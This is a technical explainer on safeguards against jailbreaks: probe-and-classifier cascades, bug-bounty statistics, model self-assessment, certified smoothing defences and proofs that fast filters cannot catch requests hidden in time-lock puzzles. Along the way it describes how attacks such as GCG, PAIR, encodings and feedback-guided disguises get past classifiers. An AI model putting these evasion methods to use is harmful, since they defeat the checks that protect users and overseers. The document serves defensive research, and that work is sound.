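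A classifier that reads only the answer $y$ computes a score $f(y)$, so it gives "Yes, of course" the same score whether a bank customer asked about opening hours or a refund. An exchange classifier also reads the question $x$ and computes $f(x,y)$, so it can score the two conversations differently. In principle it can't do worse than the output-only classifier, because its score doesn't have to depend on $x$.

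However, reading the question weakens the guarantees an exchange classifier can offer. Unlike VALID's guide model, the classifier reads text written by the attacker, who can choose that text to lower the score.

Disguising an answer also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the two results differ, they warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

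The exchange classifier assesses the user's message, then assesses the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. The classifier's drawback was that it cost about 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

### A probe and a second stage

To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe. This is a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The system works as follows:

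1. At each token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations $h_t$ by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant, which gives a score $z_t = w\cdot h_t+b$.
2. The software averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal.
3. If the average passes a first threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
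4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result passes a second threshold:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Suppose the second threshold is zero and the probe gives a chemistry student's question a score of 2. If the second classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7 and the system answers. If the second classifier gives it 3, the final score is 2.45 and the system refuses.

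Training the probe involves a difficulty with labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's share of the training penalty by

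$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens. A token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless paragraph a low score at almost no penalty, even in the dangerous answer. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag ends the reply.

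The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

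### What the 0.05% refusal rate covers

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate on this traffic was at most 0.05%.

Some honest users are refused more often than others. If one query in 1,000 concerned subjects close to the forbidden ones, and all the refusals fell on those queries, the system would refuse half of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A biologist may therefore be refused much more often than the average user.

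Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals reported in 2025, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

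In the bounty programme for the final system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each scored by an automatic grader as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the four systems they tested. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts and assume that every attempt is an independent trial.

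| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

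Cunningham and colleagues describe the last row as the strongest robustness of all the systems they evaluated. The rate is the lowest, but the counts are too small to support a ranking. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system before it, the expected number of finds in 198,000 attempts would be

$$\lambda=198{,}000\times\frac{5}{569{,}000}\approx 1.74 ,$$

and the probability of finding one or none would be

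$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)\approx 48\% .$$

If the new system were no better than the earlier one, a result this good would still happen about half the time. The data therefore don't show that the new system is stronger, or that the two are equally strong. The new system's true rate could be anywhere from about an eightieth of the earlier system's to five times as high.

The test was too small to show an improvement over the earlier system. At that system's rate, the participants would have had an 18% chance of finding nothing. They would have needed about 340,000 attempts without a find to bring that probability below 5%. The comparison with the 2025 design is more favourable but still inconclusive. At that design's rate, the expected number of finds is 3.7, and the chance of one or none is about 12%.

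The intervals from these calculations also understate the true uncertainty, because the attempts were not independent. The participants made about 114 attempts per hour of work, or one every half-minute, so most attempts must have been small changes to earlier ones. They therefore tried far fewer than 198,000 separate ideas, and several finds may be versions of one idea.

The conditions also changed between tests. The four systems guarded three different models. Starting with the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on attempts, which would have lowered the rate per attempt if it led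 to more careless attempts.

The time needed to find a vulnerability is not enough to tell whether the final system is harder to break than the two-stage system. The only find against the final system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest time to a first find for any of the four systems. But with only one find, 30 hours is also the final system's average, and the two-stage system's average was 33 hours. The fastest of five finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

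The compute measurement is much firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on rare events. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage version, but its refusal rate is somewhat higher (0.050% compared with 0.036%).

The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. An attack that got complete answers to five of the eight questions would not appear in the table. That cut-off is sensible for weapons projects that need many answers, but it would be wrong for the bank.

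No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, with considerable effort and automated tools. Because the programme missed these weaknesses, its failure to find any in the version with the probe is weak evidence that there are none. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

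### Two layers that each miss 1%

Suppose the bank runs two classifiers, either of which can block a reply, and each misses 1% of the refund promises in a test. Together they miss 0.01% if their errors are independent and 1% if their errors coincide. Between these extremes, with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

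With $\rho=0.1$, which most people would call a weak correlation, this comes to 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent errors.

That is still an average over a fixed set of promises, and an attacker looks for promises that both classifiers miss. Even with independent errors, one promise in 10,000 gets past both, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The search may take far fewer than 10,000 attempts if the attacker can tell from the system's responses which classifier blocked a reply. The attacker can then look for a disguise that defeats the first classifier, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and then for one that defeats the second. If the two disguises work together, the total is about 200 attempts. Multiplying the miss rates therefore gives the right estimate of the attempts needed only when the attacker has to defeat both classifiers at once.

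In a cascade like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++, the second classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch anything the probe has missed. If the probe misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier misses 1% of the harmful exchanges it reads, the cascade misses almost 2%. The developers therefore set the probe's threshold low, so that it rarely misses a harmful exchange. The second classifier is there mainly to reduce false refusals and computation.

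Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that the probe and the external classifier make different errors. They compared how each classifier ranked about 7,000 exchanges by suspiciousness. The exchanges came from human red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. The rankings of the probe and the small external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small external classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

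This supports using the probe, but it doesn't establish that the two classifiers' errors are independent. A rank correlation measures agreement over all 7,000 exchanges, whereas a joint miss depends on the few harmful exchanges that both classifiers score low. Both classifiers also learned from the same kind of synthetic data, and the probe's training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier, so a gap in the constitution would affect both. The collection of attacks was static, and the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to measure success.

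Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This may be true of many existing attacks, but Bosco and Srinivasan found that a published jailbreak completely evaded the activation detector on one of the models they tested.

Safeguards are more likely to fail for different reasons when they are of different kinds. Anthropic's safeguards report from May 2025 lists access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence alongside its real-time classifiers and stronger offline ones. Wording that gets past a classifier doesn't help anyone pass an identity check, though a determined attacker may do both.

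### When the model checks itself

Self-assessment, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic, adds a layer that shares almost everything with the model it checks. After each reply, the software appends a short instruction, and the same model classifies whether the conversation was potentially harmful, identifies the kind of harm, and rates how urgently a person should review it. The check needs little extra computation because the conversation is already in the model's working memory. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives a figure of under 2%.

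Self-assessment works much better with larger models. Across four model sizes, the share of harmful conversations flagged rose from about 16% to 96%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also detected kinds of misuse that the developers had left out of training. For example, when they removed the fraud examples, the model still flagged at least 80% of fraud cases. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June 2026 that other methods had not identified, so it doesn't miss all the same cases they do.

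Self-assessment did much worse when the developers used it to block replies in real time, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Its detection rate on Fable 5's ordinary traffic was 78%, and blocking that share of the successful attacks would have cut the success rate to about 17%. 凤凰网 attributes the poor result to attackers seeing which messages the system blocked and rephrasing them. Anthropic therefore runs the check in the background, where attackers get no feedback, and groups the flags by organisation each night. Human reviewers examine accounts with several high-priority flags in a day.

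O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a separate classifier, even a weak one, is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment asks the persuaded model to judge the same conversation, and relies on the extra instruction to break the attacker's framing. In the Chinese report, the model also learned to assess conversations from a stronger model's examples, so it inherits that model's blind spots. For both reasons, self-assessment is more useful alongside an independent classifier than in place of one.

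### Faults outside the classifiers

Layers can also fail together because of ordinary software problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging for flagged conversations, so the flags never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the affected conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found during development that infrastructure bugs could be as effective as a jailbreak.

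Tests of the classifiers alone would not have revealed the fault, because the classifiers were still flagging conversations. The bank could check for similar faults by regularly sending its live assistant a message that should trigger a block, then confirming that the reply was withheld and the attempt was logged.

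## Certificates against limited changes to a prompt

A classifier that caught a hostile message in testing may miss it after a small change. A certificate within a radius, the third of the five grades, rules this out for every change up to a stated size. It covers fewer inputs than a bound that holds for every prompt, but it can apply to a decision about meaning, such as whether a message asks for something harmful. Many of these certificates adapt a method from image recognition.

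### Randomized smoothing for images

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one that provably resists small changes. The method makes many copies of the image and adds normally distributed random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel of each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to the noisy copies.

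Suppose there are two labels, and the original classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of "cat" answers can fall. In the worst case it falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

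where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. This is still more than half, so the label stays the same, as long as the change is smaller than the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a 99% majority gives a radius of $0.5\times2.33\approx1.16$, and a 60% majority gives 0.13. The proof holds regardless of how the original classifier works.

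On this scale, a change of size 1 could turn one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled 49% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

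Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the estimate shows only that $p$ is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$.

### Distance between texts

Researchers measure the distance between two texts by counting changes, because a character or token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. They can count the characters or tokens that differ between two texts of the same length (the Hamming distance), or the tokens that an attacker adds, either at the end or anywhere in the text.

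None of these measures reflects how much a change alters a prompt's meaning. "Do promise me a refund" and "Do not promise me a refund" are opposite requests that differ by one word. "Promise me my £35 back" and "Confirm that you'll return the fee" have almost no words in common but ask the bank's assistant for the same thing. The attacker also has no reason to keep a change small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards doesn't need to hide the alteration, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

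### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues therefore designed a certificate for attacks that add text to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels a text as harmful or safe, and a maximum number of tokens $d$. For text added at the end, it works as follows:

1. The software gives the whole prompt to the filter.
2. It erases the last token and gives the filter what is left, then does the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to $d$.
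3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the software blocks the prompt.

To prove the certificate, let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and suppose an attacker appends $\ell\le d$ tokens. Once the software has erased the last $\ell$ tokens, $P$ remains. The filter flags it, so the software blocks the prompt. For example, if $P$ has 8 tokens and the attacker adds 5, the sixth version that the filter receives is $P$.

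The proof holds for any added tokens, however the attacker found them. If the filter is randomized and flags $P$ with probability $p$, the software blocks the altered prompt with probability at least $p$.

Erase-and-check improves on using the filter alone. Kumar and colleagues attacked their filter with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string that defeats a model. Twelve added tokens reduced the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. With $d=12$ or more, erase-and-check would have caught all of those prompts.

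The certified detection rate is the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% on 520 prompts for a filter built from the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 prompts for DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. By the rule of three, the second result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar prompts. The certified rate is also an average over a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker can choose the request as well as the suffix. For the 8% of requests that the Llama 2 filter missed, the certificate guarantees nothing, and the attacker may not need a suffix.

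### The number of checks

The software has to check many more versions of the prompt if an attacker can insert text anywhere. It must separately erase each possible block of up to $d$ tokens if the added tokens form one block, or each possible set of up to $d$ tokens if they are scattered. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of $n=50$ tokens, including the added ones, with $d=20$.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for $n=50$, $d=20$ |
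|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d+1$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About $nd$ | 811 |
| In $k$ blocks of up to $d$ tokens each | About $(nd)^k$ | Hundreds of thousands for $k=2$ |
| Scattered anywhere | About $n^d$ | About $10^{14}$ |

With DistilBERT as the filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for one block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though their prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. They also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks by checking a random 30%, but it has no certificate because it may skip the shortened prompt with the whole attack removed.

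Each additional check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 811 checks would block 56%. Erasing words can also turn a harmless message into a forbidden one. For example, a customer's message "I know you can't promise a refund" would be blocked if the filter flagged the version without "can't".

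Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. DistilBERT then accepted at least 98% of harmless prompts in all three kinds of test, but those prompts were easy and written by ChatGPT, such as questions about Marie Curie.

A majority vote, as in image smoothing, would cause fewer false alarms but weaken the certificate. Each token the attacker adds replaces one version in the vote with a new one, and in the worst case the filter misses all the new ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote could therefore certify against at most $d/2$ added tokens. Blocking a prompt when any single version is flagged makes sense when attackers gain only by making harmful prompts look safe.

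### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM takes a vote because it relies on the chatbot's own refusals instead of a separate prompt filter. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program decides which answers are jailbroken, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

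Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model answers one altered copy safely. If a tie counts as safe, the whole system answers safely when the number of safe copies, $j$, is at least half of $N$. The probability of this is

$$\sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

| Probability that one copy is safe | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 80% | 94% | 99% |
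| $\alpha=0.4$ | 40% | 32% | 25% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so extra copies help the defender only if most altered copies are safe. When most are jailbroken, extra copies help the attacker, and with 101 copies the 40% in the last row would fall to about 2%.

The certificate therefore requires a justification for taking $\alpha$ to be above one half. Robey and colleagues base theirs on an assumption they call $k$-instability: the attacker's string stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that the random changes affect at least $k$ characters of the string, which can be calculated by counting. The next table applies their formula to a prompt of 168 characters, 95 of them in the attacker's string, which were the average lengths in their experiments on Llama 2. SmoothLLM uses ten copies of the prompt and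 replaces 10% of the characters in each with characters drawn from an alphabet of 100.

| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | Probability that one copy is safe | Probability that the vote is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 12 | 9% | Under 0.1% |

As $k$ rises from 5 to 12, the same defence goes from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail on a prompt of the same length. The bank can't set $k$, because it is a property of the attack. Image smoothing avoids this problem because its proof uses only the votes on the image in question. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that future attacks will be as fragile as the ones the researchers examined, but attackers have every reason to look for less fragile ones.

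With enough copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on the open model Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. An adaptive version of GCG, optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM, did no better. But PAIR, an existing attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded about half as often as before on Vicuna and GPT-4. The reworded requests are in ordinary language, which a model can usually understand despite a few typing errors.

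### A weaker assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested $k$-instability and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attack success fell quickly at first but levelled off above zero. They replaced the assumption with one that allows exceptions. A string is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if a copy with at least $k$ changes to the string still produces a jailbreak with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

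$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ changes hit the string}].$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so $k=6$. If 24 random changes are made to a 240-character prompt that includes 100 characters from the attacker, at least six fall within the attacker's string 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 93%. They recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, though by the binomial formula three would give 98%.

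The new assumption is more realistic, but the operator still has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters. They found that the curve depends on both the model and the attack. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher level.

Another problem is that the definition applies to a single string, while the fitted curve is an average over many. A 5% average could mean that every string has a 5% chance of surviving the changes, in which case voting nearly eliminates the risk. It could also mean that 5% of strings always survive and the others never do, in which case voting does nothing about the surviving 5%.

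### Hiding tokens at random

Two methods from 2026 have much better test results than SmoothLLM, but their proofs are weaker than the papers' titles suggest. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt instead of changing characters. The system prompt and formatting stay visible. The model is also fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests from fragments, so the defence relies partly on training.

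With 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and two other attacks fell from about 70% to under 2%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. The comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the vote and how much from the extra training.

The proof starts from a sound idea. Suppose an attacker changes $r$ of the $n$ tokens, and each copy shows $m$ of them. The probability that a copy hides all the changed tokens is

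$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}.$$

In those copies the model receives the same text as before, so its answer doesn't change. In the worst case, the attacker gets the model to comply in all the others. The share of votes for refusal can therefore fall by up to $1-\rho$, and the share for compliance can rise by the same amount. Refusal is certain to win only if its original lead was more than $2(1-\rho)$.

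The paper's proof reaches this condition, but its theorem states a looser one, a lead of more than $1-2\rho$. The algorithm uses the looser condition to calculate certified radii. With 70% of tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden in only 30% of copies. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 140 percentage points, which is impossible.

A simple example confirms that the looser condition is wrong. Suppose a model complies whenever its input contains one particular token and refuses otherwise. If an attacker puts that token in the prompt, 70% of the copies contain it and the majority vote is to comply, even though every vote was to refuse before the attack. Cheng and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't support the median certified radius of eight tokens they report for this setting.

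The correct condition does allow certificates when the model sees less of the prompt. With 30% of tokens visible, the method can certify one changed token if the lead is above 60 points. With 10% visible, it can certify at most six, but the model then scored 34.2% on MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, compared with 67.9% when 70% of tokens were visible. The proof also compares texts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones.

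### Disrupting a prompt and repairing it

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues try to keep the protection of random changes without making the prompt hard to read. They change characters or words at random in each copy of the prompt, then have software repair the copy, for example by correcting the spelling, translating it or paraphrasing it. If most copies lead to an answer instead of a refusal, the system answers the original prompt. The repair step comes from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which introduced SemanticSmooth, a method that votes over rewritten copies without disrupting them first.

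Lin and colleagues prove that the vote is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}} .$$

For ten copies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, each copy would need at least an 89% probability of being safe. The paper describes this bound as tight, but by the exact binomial formula about 70% is enough. More importantly, the proof does not show that any attack satisfies the condition. The paper assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, which may not hold for an attack written in ordinary language.

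Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. The table gives success rates on Vicuna for attacks that the researchers prepared against the undefended model, and its last column gives accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
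| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify reduces accuracy for honest users much less than erase-and-check or SmoothLLM, which both roughly halved it. Its main drawback is that it's slow, since ten copies took 7.7 seconds compared with 0.7 for one. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended model, its success rate rose to 12% for erase-and-check, 60% for SmoothLLM and 22% for disrupt-and-rectify. They didn't run an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo, which even without adaptation was the most successful attack against every defence in the table except SmoothLLM, where it tied with PAIR.

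### Why a radius misses changes of wording

The rates in the table are consistent with the limits of the certificates. GCG adds a string to a request, which is the case erase-and-check covers, and it never succeeded. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo reword or reframe the request, so the original is no longer among the shortened versions and the filter may never receive it. The 37% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that succeeded don't contradict the certificate, because they were outside its radius.

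A larger radius would not solve this. Suppose the bank wanted the certificate around "Promise me my £35 back" to cover rewordings of the same length. A rewording might replace every token, so the radius would have to equal the length of the message. That radius would also include every other message of that length, such as a question about opening hours, and the filter would have to block them all.

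Erase-and-check can in principle handle a new framing that leaves the request intact, such as a long story around it. But if 500 tokens of the story come before a 100-token request, checking every block of up to 500 tokens takes about 175,000 calls to the filter. A harmless message of the same length would go through as many checks, and a single false alarm would block it.

The natural alternative is to measure distance by meaning, so that every paraphrase is close to the original. Some earlier certificates for text classifiers do this in a limited way. Kumar and colleagues describe one that covers replacing words with synonyms from a predefined list. Such a certificate covers only the substitutions on its list, and nobody has an exact definition of "asks for the same thing" that covers every sentence an attacker might write. SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify sample some paraphrases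 at random, but the attacker may choose one outside the sample.

Certificates with small radii are useful against attackers who control only a small part of the input. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a payment reference, for example, can't reword the customer's question. If the reference takes up 5 of 50 tokens and each copy shows 5 tokens at random, 58% of the copies hide the whole reference. By the correct condition for random hiding, a lead of more than 85 percentage points would then certify the assistant's choice between "explain" and "pass to staff" against anything written in those five positions. But the assistant would see only a tenth of the text in each copy when making that choice. Since the bank knows where the reference is, it could get the same protection more easily by leaving the reference out when the assistant makes the choice.

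## Proofs that some filters cannot work

Every control described so far can let some harmful text through. Several groups have tried to prove that better engineering cannot fix this for filters, which are programs that check or rewrite a model's input or output.

The best-known proof is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which shows that for some models, no fast filter can tell certain hostile prompts from innocent ones. The hostile prompts contain a harmful request locked inside a cryptographic puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

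### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that nobody can open until a certain time has passed. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a design in 1996 that is quick to lock and slow to open. The creator multiplies two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and publishes $n$ and $r$. The solution, which serves as the key to the message, is

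$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n ,$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and dividing by $n$. Someone who doesn't know $p$ and $q$ has to do the squarings one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, take $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, so $n=77$. The solver squares ten times, keeping the remainder on division by 77 at each step, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$ directly. In a real puzzle $n$ has hundreds of digits, and the creator can demand billions of squarings with very little extra work.

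Cryptographers believe the solver has no shortcut because decades of work haven't found one, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer could find $p$ and $q$ and break this design.

### Hiding a request from a fast filter

In the theorem, a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its developers may query the model to train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations. It must accept most innocent prompts, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

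Let $G$ be any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model $M'$ and a hostile source of prompts $G'$ for which three things hold:

1. Prompts from $G'$ get $M'$ to answer harmful requests.
2. On almost all prompts from $G$, $M'$ behaves like an ordinary model.
3. A filter whose running time is well below $t^\varepsilon$ can hardly do better than chance at telling prompts from $G'$ and $G$ apart. Here $t$ is the number of squarings in the puzzle, which $M'$ has time to carry out, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

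The proof relies on the random choices made in writing a prompt. Suppose $G$ writes messages to the bank, tossing a coin to choose between "Hi" and "Hello", another to choose between "charge" and "fee", and so on. Anyone who knows how $G$ works can recover the coin tosses from the message. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, converts the puzzle into digits that look random, and uses these digits in place of the coin tosses. The result is an ordinary message about a bank charge. $M'$ recovers the digits, does the squarings, unlocks the request and answers it. A filter without time for the squarings can't distinguish the digits from real coin tosses, so it can't distinguish the hostile message from an innocent one.

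The innocent prompts must be varied because the message has to contain the whole puzzle, which takes thousands of bits. If the bank's customers could only choose from a menu of 300 questions, each message would carry about 8 bits, too few for an attacker to hide a puzzle in.

Ball and colleagues also prove two versions of the result that cover filters slower than the model, as long as the filters' running time isn't astronomical. In one version, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, which the filter may also know. Both versions require a model built to cooperate with attackers.

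### Testing the premises

The model $M'$ checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys any request the puzzle unlocks. No bank's assistant is known to do this. Ball and colleagues accept that the behaviour is contrived, but point out that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

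*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of the work, adds experiments with a filter called Llama Guard. Existing jailbreaks got past the filter 34% of the time. Disguising them with simple encodings raised the rate to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. Real filters can therefore miss text that a more capable model could decode. But a developer could train a filter to recognise these encodings, whereas the theorem concerns a disguise that a fast filter could not detect however much it was trained.

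**How much faster must the filter be?** The theorem only covers filters whose running time is below a power of $t$, which is much stricter than requiring a fraction of $t$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps, but not one that uses a tenth of the model's computing time, which is closer to what developers build. A time-lock puzzle might defeat that filter too, because cryptographers think that repeated squaring can hardly be sped up at all, but this would need a separate proof.

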